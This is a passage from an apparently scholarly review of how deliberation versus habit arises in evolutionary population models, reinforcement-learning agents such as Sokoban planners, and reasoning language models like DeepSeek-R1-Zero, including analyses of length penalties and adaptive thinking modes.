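which is about 27.5 in this example. If w is zero, no lag is long enough. The population may overshoot its resting point, but the swings die away. For any given w above zero, the formula implies that the shortest lag that can produce cycles is just over 4/w, so strong interference makes them much easier to get. If c + w is greater than 1, control never gets started, because a lone controlled agent pays more than deliberation could possibly be worth. Lasting cycles may be unusual more generally: *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2022) notes that few studies of this kind of feedback have reported them.

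Rand and colleagues tried five variations and found cycles in all of them. When both feedbacks had a lag, cycles required the environment to respond much more slowly than the cost of control did. When interference depended on how much automatic agents consumed, not just on their number, neither type could drive out the other. A version with a tipping point in the environment also produced cycles when automatic agents benefited controlled ones, as they might by buying unhealthy food from them, but only if the environment responded quickly. The other two versions simulated individual agents, each with its own inherited probability of using control. In a population of 100 agents, the average probability rose and fell once the lag was long enough. Letting the population size vary added booms and crashes.

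These results suggest that the cycles are robust within this family of models. The collapse of past civilisations partly inspired Rand and colleagues, but they call the historical evidence for such cycles "at best suggestive". In the equations, control can always return because its share of the population can become tiny but never reaches zero. In a real population, control could die out in a crash, and only mutation or migration would bring it back.

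### Scarce food and faster rivals

The basic model simply assumes that deliberation puts an agent at a disadvantage. *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control* (Tomlin, Rand and colleagues, 2015) describes earlier simulations in which the disadvantage arises because deliberating agents lose contests over food. Food is the scarce resource, and agents lose energy at every step. An agent acting automatically eats whatever it finds. An agent using control works out how much to eat and how much to store, which helps because a meal does less good to an agent that is already well fed. But if the two reach the same food together, the automatic one gets it. Every agent can act either way, and its inherited probability of using control starts at zero.

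Control did best when food was scarce and the population small. Larger populations had more contests, which favoured automatic agents, and plentiful food made storage less useful. When food was more plentiful, agents settled on using control some of the time within a range of population sizes.

Control declined when its success removed these conditions. In one set of simulations, well-fed populations grew. If growth was easy, small populations first evolved a high level of control, then became crowded, and automatic behaviour returned. If growth was hard, small populations died out before control could evolve, while larger ones survived long enough for control to replace automatic behaviour almost completely. In another set, well-fed populations with high levels of control could enrich their environment. Cycles appeared when the environment was initially neither very poor nor very rich. In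 the poorest environments, control evolved but never produced enough surplus energy to enrich them, and in the richest, it had too little advantage to evolve.

Toupo, Strogatz and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary game dynamics of controlled and automatic decision-making*, modelled this story mathematically, with each agent either wholly automatic or wholly controlled. Eating a portion z of a food item adds z/(a + z) to fitness, so each extra mouthful adds less. Automatic agents eat the item at once, while controlled agents spread it evenly over the expected wait for the next one. If a is 0.15 and both types find food on one step in five, automatic agents gain about 0.17 per step and controlled agents about 0.57. If both find food on nine steps in ten, planning makes little difference, with gains of about 0.78 and 0.86.

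The equations also give automatic agents an advantage in getting food. In a fixed environment, controlled agents take over when food is scarce and this advantage is small, and automatic agents take over when food is plentiful and the advantage is large. The two types can coexist stably when food is plentiful and the advantage is small. When food is scarce and the advantage is large, whichever type is already common keeps the other out.

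That last result affects whether deliberation can appear at all. In the example with food on one step in five, if automatic agents have an advantage of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, a lone controlled agent gets only a tenth as much food as it would without faster rivals. Its fitness is about 0.12, compared with 0.17 for the automatic agents around it. In a population of controlled agents, each has a fitness of 0.57, and a lone automatic invader has only 0.33. Selection would therefore preserve deliberation if it were already common, but would prevent it from spreading from a rare mutation.

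Toupo and colleagues produced cycles by adding delayed feedback from the population to the environment. In one example (a = 0.8), control gradually increased the automatic agents' advantage by making the population denser. Cycles required a lag of more than about 104 time units and a chance of finding food between 0.10 and 0.52. In another example (a = 1.5), control gradually made food more plentiful. Cycles then required a lag of more than about 446 time units and an advantage for the automatic agents between about 0.25 and 0.40.

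In *The Janus face of Darwinian competition*, Hintze, Phillips and Hertwig (2015) found a related effect of competition in simulated agents that could gather more or less evidence before deciding. Under weak competition, the agents evolved to sample often and decide accurately, which benefited both individuals and the population.

### Stable differences between individuals

A population can also keep both kinds of agent without cycling. *Evolutionary emergence of responsive and unresponsive personalities* (Wolf, van Doorn and Weissing, 2008) models animals choosing between two feeding patches, where the better patch depends on the state of the environment. A responsive animal gives up some fitness to find out the state, then goes to the better patch. An unresponsive one uses the same rule whatever the state. The more animals use a patch, the less each one gets from it.

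In their example, finding out which patch is better lowers an animal's payoff by 0.2. If no other animal is responsive, the information adds 0.5, so a responsive mutant does well. As its descendants crowd into the better patch, the information becomes less valuable. When 32% of the population is responsive, the information adds only the 0.2 lost in getting it, so neither type has an advantage. Simulated populations of 5,000 reached this mixture whether they began all responsive or all unresponsive. Crowding reduces the benefit of responsiveness immediately, so the population doesn't overshoot the balance as it does in the models with a long lag.

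However, the balance of benefits and drawbacks fixes only the overall share of responsive choices. A population could reach 32% with some animals always responsive and the rest never, or with every animal responsive 32% of the time. To get lasting types, Wolf and colleagues added a second choice and reduced the penalty for responsiveness in animals that had been responsive the first time, as might happen if they had learned to read the cues. Even a very small reduction was enough to make individuals consistent. Real animals also differ in this way. Some great tits readily adjust when feeding conditions change, while others stick to habits that worked before.

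### Thinking before helping a stranger

In 2016 Adam Bear and David Rand published a model in which selection can keep both modes within one agent. *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) restates and extends it. Agents meet in pairs, and each can help the other. In the paper's main example, helping lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 4. Some encounters are one-shot, and an agent always does best by refusing to help in these. The rest have future consequences, for example because the same two agents will meet again, so an agent does better to help if its partner also helps.

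Intuition carries no penalty but gives the same response in both kinds of encounter. Deliberation identifies the encounter correctly but carries a penalty that varies at random between 0 and 1. Each agent inherits an intuitive response and a threshold T, and deliberates when the penalty is T or less.

Selection favours either an intuitive defector, which never helps or deliberates, or a dual-process cooperator, which helps by default but uses deliberation to avoid helping in one-shot encounters. If q is the share of encounters with future consequences, deliberation spares the dual-process cooperator the payoff it would lose by helping in the remaining 1 − q. It therefore does best to deliberate only when the loss from deliberating is less than 1 − q times the loss from helping. Selection favours this strategy once q passes about 0.3, where the agent deliberates in about 70% of encounters.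 When q is 0.8, it deliberates in only 20%. It uses both modes because the loss from deliberating varies between encounters. If that loss were always the same, the agent would do best to deliberate either always or never.

In this model, deliberation only makes agents less helpful. Jagau and van Veelen (2016), in *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam*, traced this result to the assumption that every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A dual-process defector refuses by default and deliberates in order to help when there are future consequences. Deliberation benefits it only if its partner helps too, and a partner of the same type helps only after deliberating. Under that assumption, a partner with threshold T deliberates with probability T, and mutual help is worth 3, so deliberation is worth 3qT. If q is below one-third, this is always less than T, and selection lowers the threshold until nobody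 deliberates. If q is above one-third, selection raises the threshold until everyone always deliberates, and then an agent that helps by default when the cost of deliberating is high can do better. But if costs cluster around a typical value, the partner's chance of deliberating can rise steeply with the threshold and then level off, which allows a stable threshold between never and always deliberating.

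*A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017), the article that grew out of this work, confirms that dual-process defectors can evolve. The seminar summary also describes populations in which agents wait to see whether an encounter will continue instead of deliberating about it. Where waiting is possible, it is an alternative to deliberation that may use fewer resources.

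Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016), in *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, object that true altruists cannot survive in the model, although they seem to make up a large share of real populations. Part of the answer is that a dual-process cooperator in the model does help strangers at a loss to itself whenever it acts on intuition in a one-shot encounter. But it helps by mistake, and would stop if thinking used no resources. Whether this counts as altruism depends on whether the word describes what an agent does or what it would choose on reflection.

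Bear and colleagues relaxed two other assumptions, that deliberation is always right and that intuition can't tell the encounters apart at all. In their example, deliberation is right 90% of the time, so an agent that deliberates will sometimes refuse to help in an encounter with future consequences and lose the benefits of cooperation. Once such encounters make up more than three-quarters of the total, the best threshold is zero, and agents cooperate without ever deliberating. When intuition could pick up some cues, selection sometimes favoured agents that used them. But when future consequences were common enough, it favoured agents whose intuition ignored the cues and always cooperated. The model put no penalty on using the cues, so selection favoured the simpler rule because it worked better.

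Other researchers placed the agents on social networks, where they met only their neighbours. According to *Thinking Fast and Slow on Networks* (2018), selection still favoured either the intuitive defector or the dual-process cooperator.

The human evidence is mixed. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* combined 67 studies, with 17,647 participants, in which experimenters pushed people towards intuition or deliberation during economic games. Bear and colleagues cite it as evidence that intuition makes people more cooperative in one-shot games but has no effect when cooperating could benefit them. But some replications found no sign of intuitive cooperation, as *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* points out. Even firm evidence of intuitive cooperation would not show whether people inherit the habit or learn it from everyday life, where most encounters have consequences.

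### What the modellers supplied

In all these models, researchers built both modes into the agents before selection began, making one faster or less resource-intensive and the other more flexible. Selection determined only how many agents used each mode, or how often. On the grading used earlier, this is at best a division of labour between supplied parts. Tomlin and colleagues also gave controlled agents the best possible plan for eating and storing food, though they concede that calculating it is almost certainly beyond any real agent. They did let the automatic rule evolve over generations, and control still rose and fell.

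Wolf and colleagues come closest to asking whether selection would produce two distinct modes if agents could be moderately responsive, for example by sampling their surroundings quickly but not thoroughly. They expect the answer to depend on the shape of the trade-off between effort and benefit. If moderate responsiveness brings most of the benefit for a small part of the effort, selection should favour a single intermediate type. Two types should evolve only if moderate responsiveness does worse than a mixture of the extremes, for instance because merely starting to deliberate takes effort.

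## When training by reward alone produces thinking

The agents in the population models could deliberate from the start. Training by reward is a harder test of whether deliberation emerges, because an agent may begin with no slow mode and still acquire something like one. Thinking brings no reward, changes nothing outside the agent, and delays any reward the agent could be earning, so one would expect training that strengthens only what leads to reward to eliminate it.

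### Thoughts as actions

In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) treat a thought as an action that an agent can choose. Their thought Markov decision process adds a thought state, τ, to the environment state, s, and the agent's policy depends on both. At each step the agent takes either an ordinary action, which can change s and earn reward, or a thought action, which changes only τ and earns nothing. For a language model, s is the question plus the answer so far, and τ is the working that the grader ignores.

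A discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes delayed rewards worth less by multiplying a reward once for every step the agent waits for it. Hanna and Corrado discount thoughts and actions equally. They also assume the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks, which suits a board game better than driving. They rule out negative rewards, because an agent facing a penalty might keep thinking just to delay it.

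A thought can be useful in this model because the policy may act differently in different thought states. By changing τ, the agent switches to a different behaviour that its policy already contains.

### Why learning selects thoughts that the best policy would skip

A fully optimal policy in this model never thinks. Thoughts earn no reward, so an agent that thinks must eventually stop and take an ordinary action if it is to earn anything. Thoughts also leave the environment unchanged, so an action taken after k thoughts was already available before them. A policy that skipped those thoughts but otherwise behaved the same way would collect the same rewards k steps sooner, and with a discount factor below 1 they would be worth more.

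An agent that is still learning is in a different position. Most reinforcement learning methods approximate a cycle in which the agent estimates how good its current policy is, then switches in each state to whichever action looks best on those estimates. At the second step, a thought beats acting at once if

γ v(s, τ′) > q(s, τ, a) for every ordinary action a.

Here v(s, τ′) is the value of following the current policy from τ′, the thought state that the thought leads to, and q(s, τ, a) is the value of taking action a now and following that policy afterwards. It follows that if learning replaces an ordinary action with a thought, the current policy must already do better from τ′ than from τ, which is Hanna and Corrado's main theorem.

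Suppose that the discount factor γ is 0.9, the best immediate action is worth 0.5, and the action available after one thought is worth 0.8. Thinking first is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the agent learns to think first. This would still be better than acting immediately if reaching the better action took four thoughts (0.52), but not if it took five (0.47). As training continues, the agent may learn to take the better action immediately. Acting immediately is then worth 0.8 and thinking first is still worth 0.72, so the agent stops thinking first. It would stop even if the immediate action improved only to 0.73, so habit can replace deliberation even when it leads to a slightly worse action.

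Hanna and Corrado show thinking emerge and then disappear in an agent that moves along a row of ten states with a goal at the right-hand end. The agent has two thought states. Under its initial policy, it always walks away from the goal in the first and towards it in the second. After one round of improvement, an agent in the first thought state switches to the second and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it no longer switches when it is near the goal, though it still does so further away. After ten, it walks right from every position without switching. The change spreads outwards from the goal because the agent can skip the switch in one position once it can skip it in the next position to the right.

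Real agents learn from samples, so they must stumble on a reward before they can learn from it. Thinking can help here too. An agent's default policy might reach the goal on 1% of attempts, while its policy in another thought state would reach it on 50%. If the agent switches to that state on 10% of attempts, thinking leads to the goal on about 5% of all attempts. But this again requires a better policy that the agent can switch to. If every thought state began with the same useless policy, the agent would have no reason to think.

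### Language models and a small grid

To test whether language models have a better way of answering to switch to before any reward training, Hanna and Corrado asked eleven open models to add five four-digit numbers. None was right more than about 7% of the time when answering directly. When Hanna and Corrado wrote the running totals into the prompt, leaving only the last addition to do, accuracy ranged from 28.5% to 96.1%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 5% to 96%. This shows that good working would raise a model's expected reward, as the theorem requires, but not that a model would produce such working unprompted. They did no reward training on these models.

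The experiment used an agent in a five-by-five grid. The agent could move, or output the letters A, B or C, which had no effect on the grid. It first learned to imitate a player that went to the bottom right corner after an A and the top left after a B. It was then rewarded only for visiting the bottom right corner and then the top left, which it had never practised as a single task. The agent learned much faster than an identical one that could not output letters. Agents without the earlier training never learned the task. Letters made up about 30% of the successful agent's actions at first and settled at about 15%, or two in an episode of fourteen steps. By then it output A, walked to the first corner, output B and walked to the second.

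The agent without letters also made some progress, because two or three moves downwards were enough to trigger its habit of going to the bottom corner. So thinking in this grid is a convenient way to trigger skills the agent had already learned by imitation. Under this reference's grading, this counts as a division of labour between supplied parts.

### What could stop habit from absorbing thought

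The proof that the best policy never thinks assumes that the policy can store the right action for every situation. If deliberation uses resources, it will last only if the fast policy cannot learn everything found through deliberation. Limited capacity or an endless supply of new situations might prevent the fast policy from doing so.

Neither a small network nor a long task is enough on its own to produce deliberation. A small network can store all the right answers if the same few situations keep coming back, and an agent that has learned to walk right can handle a corridor of any length. Deliberation needs a stream of new problems that no rule available to the fast policy can solve. The addition test suggests one way this can happen. The rule for adding numbers is short, but carrying it out takes several steps in sequence. A language model has only a fixed amount of computation for each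 token, so it is limited more by the number of steps it can take than by memory.

Deliberation can also last when γ is 1, because waiting doesn't reduce the return. An agent that thinks before acting then does exactly as well as one that acts at once, so training doesn't select against thoughts, even useless ones.

### Planning in networks without a planner

The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to play it without giving the network a model of the game or a search procedure. The network ran its three layers three times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of levels it had never seen, compared with 84% for the best rival network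 with built-in planning structure.

The full training set had 900,000 levels, and even in an empty eight-by-eight room, the player and four boxes can be arranged in about 38 million ways. When Guez and colleagues trained on only 10,000 levels, a smaller network's success rate was 33.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on familiar ones, while the larger network's was only 6.5 points lower. This is the opposite of what we would expect if being less able to memorise made a network rely more on planning. A general method for solving puzzles also takes capacity and computation, so a tight limit may rule out deliberation instead of encouraging it.

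Doing well on new levels does not prove that the network plans, so in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of the same design. They trained linear classifiers on its activity to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later step there or push a box off it, and in which direction. These worked far better than classifiers trained only on the board. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended several routes at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes dropped one that turned out to be blocked.

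Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plans. In levels with a short and a long route, they added activity representing the long route to the network. The agent took that route between 90% and 99% of the time, depending on the layer, against about 30% when they added random activity of similar strength. They were less successful at redirecting a box, managing it 56% to 81% of the time. This is good evidence that the agent acts on the plans the classifiers detect.

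Extra time also helps. Guez and colleagues made the trained agent wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level and found that it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network gained nothing from waiting. Bush and colleagues found that the routes they decoded became more accurate while the agent waited, and that the benefit of waiting appeared at about the same point in training as the routes.

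In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that their agent, which had no action for waiting, sometimes walked in a small circle before touching any box, although every step carried a penalty of 0.1. Most circles came in the first five moves. The decoded plan was worse than usual when a circle began and improved faster than usual while it lasted. Giving the agent six free steps of waiting removed about three-quarters of the early circles, and agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty did more of that instead of circling. Six steps of circling lose only 0.6 points, while finishing a level earns 10. Reward training selected for delay despite the penalty, with no human example to copy.

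Taufeeque and colleagues agree that the network has a plan which guides its moves, but they doubt that it searches in the usual sense. They found no sign that it assigns values to competing plans and picks the highest, and the levels where waiting helped were not those that need the most work from a standard search program. They have low confidence in this conclusion. Whether or not the agent searches, it has one process that it runs for longer when the plan is poor. This is closer to the single adjustable process proposed as an alternative to dual-process theories than to two separate modes.

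Their training curves are also relevant to absorption. The benefit of extra waiting appeared within the first 70 million steps and grew until about 200 million. It then persisted on hard levels but slowly declined on medium ones, perhaps because the fast policy was absorbing what it could of that benefit. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest instead that the agent had become better at choosing when to pause, which would also reduce the benefit of a forced wait. It is unclear how far these findings extend beyond such puzzles. The network's layout matches the board square by square, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

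### DeepSeek-R1

Language models also learn from human text. The best-documented case is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company took a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and trained it by reward on mathematics, programming and logic, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely.

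DeepSeek gave equal weight to rewarding correct answers and rewarding a format in which the model put its reasoning between two markers before giving its answer. DeepSeek also prompted the model to think first, but did not reward length or any particular way of reasoning. There was no penalty per token either, so by the argument about γ, training did not select against thinking.

Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew steadily longer, reaching hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem. Words that suggest checking or doubt, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", became five to seven times as common. "Wait" rarely appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000.

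DeepSeek presents that last change as an "aha moment" in which the model learned to reconsider. However, the report gives counts of reflective words, and longer responses will contain more of almost any word. Length and accuracy also both jumped after DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, so some of the late rise in "wait" may be due to the higher limit.

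The training method might have lengthened responses by itself. Many implementations divide an answer's score by its length. A wrong answer with a score of −1 is then penalised 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens but only 0.001 if it has 1,000, so training discourages long failures less than short ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) partly attributes the growth in R1-Zero's responses to this bias. In an experiment in *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model trained on right and wrong answers wrote longer responses than one trained on right answers alone, which supports this explanation. The bias explains why failures get longer, but it can hardly account for a fivefold rise in accuracy.

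### Did reward create the reasoning or amplify it?

DeepSeek's account of the base model gives reason to doubt that the reasoning was new. The training text came from web pages and e-books and included much mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledges that it also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model had therefore been trained on many examples of reasoning, and DeepSeek describes reward training as selecting good candidates from those the model could already produce. In Hanna and Corrado's terms, the model could use a thought to switch to a better policy, which human text had supplied.

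The main evidence for amplification comes from giving models many attempts at each problem. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A base model that gets a problem right on 2% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128. Across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the reward-trained models did better on one attempt, but their base models caught up and overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

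Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, so lucky guesses do not explain its success. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers. As training went on, success on single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning solved problems that its base model could not.

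Results from 2026 fit the same pattern. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model answered correctly only after reward training, and found that the base model could solve every one within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's single-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered its 64-attempt score from 66.7% to 63.3%. The benefit of training also depends on the starting model. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), a small Qwen model checked its work and backtracked more often before training than a Llama model of similar size, and it gained far more from the same kind of training.

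There is some evidence on the other side, though less of it. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) gives three examples in which a Llama model learned to verify, correct and backtrack through reward training alone, though the reward included a term for length and the model had already learned to follow instructions. The study of the 29 problems found that longer training modestly improved reasoning, though it improved formatting much more. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) credits reward training with a few decisions that the base model would not make.

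A few changed decisions could matter a great deal. Suppose a solution depends on five choices, and the base model makes each correctly 10% of the time. It will solve the problem once in 100,000 attempts, so a test of ordinary size would not turn up a complete solution, even though each step is within the model's ability. If training raises the accuracy of each choice to 90%, the model will succeed on 59% of attempts.

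Training on that problem alone would not work, because 16 attempts would almost never include a success to reward. With a problem that needs only one of the choices, 16 attempts include a success about 81% of the time. The order of the problems may therefore decide whether reward training extends what a model can do, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable order can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), similarly concludes that reward training mostly makes success more reliable where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of the model's competence.

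Amplification better describes most of these experiments, and probably much of what happened in R1-Zero. The model learned to check its work and start again largely from text, and reward made it do so more often and for longer. R1-Zero is therefore weak evidence that scarcity produces deliberation. The pacing Sokoban agent is rather stronger evidence, because it was not trained on text.

Training by reward can also produce reasoning in a mode meant to work without it. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studied models that can answer with or without written reasoning. The models were trained by reward only in the mode without it. Accuracy rose, but largely because the models began reasoning within their supposedly direct answers. Whereas training in the ten-state example turned the result of a thought into a habit, here it made the quick mode slower, presumably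 because writing out the working was easier to learn than doing without it.

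## How current language models divide effort between quick and slow answers

A language model can answer a question at once or reason at length first. If training penalises token use, the argument from limited resources implies that the model will answer easy questions at once and save long reasoning for hard ones. Dual-process control also requires distinct fast and slow modes, whereas a model could instead increase its reasoning gradually with the difficulty of the question.

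### What a length penalty should do

Developers usually subtract a small penalty per token from the reward of 1 for a correct answer. In an invented example, a model gets an easy question right 95% of the time without reasoning. It gets a hard one right 5% of the time without reasoning and 60% of the time after 4,000 tokens of reasoning.

| Question and length of reasoning | Chance of being right | Score, losing 0.1 per 1,000 tokens | Score, losing 0.2 per 1,000 tokens | Score, adaptive penalty |
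|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, none | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Easy, 1,000 tokens | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Easy, 4,000 tokens | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Hard, none | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Hard, 1,000 tokens | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Hard, 4,000 tokens | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.12 |

With the smaller penalty, the best policy is to answer the easy question at once and reason for 4,000 tokens on the hard one. With the larger penalty, long reasoning is penalised more than the added accuracy is worth, so the best policy is to give up on the hard question. An adaptive penalty avoids this by multiplying the larger penalty by the share of attempts that the model gets right on each question. The last column assumes that the model already answers the easy question at once and the hard one at length, which makes those shares 95% and 60%. This is also the best policy under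 the resulting penalties, so the model would gain nothing by changing it.

Whether training should produce modes or a smooth scale depends on how reasoning improves the chance of success. Suppose that chance is 1 − e^(−n/d) after n tokens, where d is larger for harder questions, and that each token subtracts c. The best length is then

n = d ln(1/(cd)),

or zero once cd reaches 1. With c at 0.0001, the best length is about 460 tokens when d is 100 and 2,300 when d is 1,000. It peaks at about 3,700 and falls to about 950 when d is 9,000, because reasoning about very hard questions is rarely worth the penalty. Every length up to the peak is best for some question, so there is no gap. A gap would require something extra, such as a fixed penalty for starting to reason, or questions that come in only two kinds.

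### Adaptive penalties and a smooth scale

Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, applied an adaptive penalty to DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model that already reasoned at length. The model made K attempts at each training question, and an answer of n tokens earned

(1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − βn × max(s, 1/K),

where s is the share of correct attempts and β sets the strength of the penalty. The term 1/K keeps a small penalty in place when every attempt fails.

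Token use fell by about half, with little change in accuracy. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the trained model used about 500 tokens on the easiest problems and nearly 3,000 on the hardest. Xiang and colleagues call the increase "smooth and proportional", which suggests that effort varies continuously rather than switching between two modes. But these figures are averages, and a mixture of very short and very long answers could produce the same increase if the long ones became more common as the problems got harder.

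With β at one ten-millionth, spending 10,000 tokens on a question that the model always solved lowered the reward by only 0.001. Such a small penalty can still matter because GRPO, the training method, in its usual form subtracts the average reward for attempts at the same question and then divides by the spread of those rewards. When all the attempts are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and the division turns tiny differences into full-strength training signals, as Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) explain in *Learning When to Think*.

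After training, the model used 5.35 times as many tokens on hard questions as on easy ones, compared with 2.41 times before. Part of this difference may come from the test, which limited answers to 4,096 tokens. The original model averaged 3,906 tokens on AIME problems, so many of its answers probably hit the limit, which would have lowered its ratio.

Because this reward includes a measure of difficulty, the designers directly rewarded the model for saving tokens on easy questions. Another model in the comparison had a ratio of 4.57. Its training penalty applied only to correct answers and included no explicit measure of difficulty, but models answer easy questions correctly more often, so the penalty also fell mainly on easy questions.

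Shorter answers also contained less checking. The trained model's answers were 49% as long as the original model's, but had only 34% as many words that suggest verification per answer and 38% as many that suggest backtracking. Planning words fell to 45%, a slightly larger drop than in length, although Xiang and colleagues conclude that training largely spared planning.

A length penalty can also shorten reasoning that a model does not put into words. In *Learning When to Stop*, Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model to reason by feeding its internal state back in as its next input. At first, it took six of these steps on every arithmetic problem. After reward training, it took between zero and six, averaging about 1.8, while accuracy stayed at about 50%. It tended to take more steps on the problems it got wrong. The reward again depended on difficulty, favouring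 shorter reasoning when every attempt was correct and longer reasoning when some failed.

### Three modes supplied by the designers

Kassenaar and colleagues tried to give a model, also with 1.5 billion parameters, separate modes. It begins each response with NoThink, Short or Long, then reasons in that mode. A correct Long answer earned a reward of 1 regardless of length. A correct answer earned up to 1.3 in NoThink and up to 1.2 in Short, but these rewards fell with every token. The reward for a correct answer was therefore highest in NoThink below about 800 tokens, in Short from there to about 3,000, and in Long above that. Any NoThink answer longer than 1,024 tokens, or Short answer longer than 3,000, counted as wrong.

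At first the model never chose a mode unprompted, so the researchers forced some of its answers into each mode for the first 45 of the 90 training steps. They also added a balancing term, which encouraged correct answers in any mode that made up less than a third of answers and discouraged wrong answers in overused modes.

On MATH-500, the model with all three modes had an accuracy of 0.782, compared with 0.796 for the original model, while the mean length fell from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens. It mostly used NoThink on the easiest problems and Long on the hardest, although its training did not include the difficulty ratings. Kassenaar and colleagues also trained three models limited to one mode each. Their results suggest that a model with no choice of mode would need about 27% more tokens to reach the same accuracy. On easier grade-school problems, the three-mode model used 76% fewer tokens than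 the original, but its accuracy fell from 0.831 to 0.781.

The designers supplied the modes, the caps and a reward that gave each mode its own range of lengths. Training matched the modes to the questions, so the division of labour was between supplied parts. Kassenaar and colleagues removed some of this support by making the reward equal for all modes after step 60 and phasing out the balancing term by step 85. The model was still using all three modes at step 90, but five steps without the balancing term is a very short test. With equal rewards, the model could also write its short answers in Long mode without risking a cap, so nothing in the reward would keep the quick modes in use indefinitely.

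Zhu, Chen and Mao (2025) consider a choice between thinking and not thinking too crude. In *Think in Blocks*, their model first picks a number of reasoning blocks, from zero upwards, and then fills them. Users can override this number by setting a minimum or maximum. The reward penalises each block and adds a bonus for using none, so answering without reasoning is still a special case.

### Why one mode tends to take over

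Kassenaar and colleagues had first tried two modes, Short and Long, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In every version, the model settled on a single mode within 30 to 50 steps. It chose Long when there was no bonus for short answers and Short when the bonus was too large. Answers labelled Short still averaged about 1,000 tokens, the same as those labelled Long.

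Having two modes offered no advantage on these puzzles. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both difficulty levels, and extra reasoning did not fix the failed attempts. The model's collapse to a single mode therefore fits Milli and colleagues' analysis, in which one system is enough when problems are alike.

A model can also lose a mode that would have been useful. If one mode gets slightly more reward early in training, the model uses it more often, which gives training more chances to strengthen it. Eventually the other mode becomes too rare to learn from. Similarly, in the population models of automatic and controlled agents, one type almost always took over when the environment didn't change. The balancing term makes a mode less rewarding as it becomes more common, much like crowding in Wolf and colleagues' feeding patches.

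Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, trace collapse towards not thinking to two details of GRPO. First, GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. Suppose a model answers a question correctly four times, with three short answers that earn 1.2 each and a long one that earns 1. The average is 1.15, so training makes the long answer less likely even though it is correct. Second, GRPO usually divides by length, which may also have lengthened R1-Zero's responses. This division weakens the training signal on each token of a long correct answer. The model chooses whether to think in a single token, so a successful long answer barely strengthens the choice to think.

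Their remedy gives correct short answers a bonus without penalising correct long ones, weights answers of different lengths more evenly, and strengthens the signal on the token that sets the mode. Before reward training, they had trained the model on answers with reasoning from one DeepSeek model and answers without reasoning from another, so it had copied both modes but had not learned when to use them. At that point, the 1.5-billion-parameter version skipped thinking on 42% of MATH-500 problems and on 54% of the much harder problems from the 2024 AIME. After reward training, it skipped thinking on 70% of MATH-500 problems but only 4% of AIME problems. This is unusually clear evidence that selection can teach a model when to use each mode, although the modes themselves came from the earlier training.

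The no-thinking mode did not always give quick answers. A version limited to that mode still wrote an average of 10,751 tokens per 2024 AIME problem, presumably because it worked through the problem in the answer itself.

### Overthinking when tokens have no price

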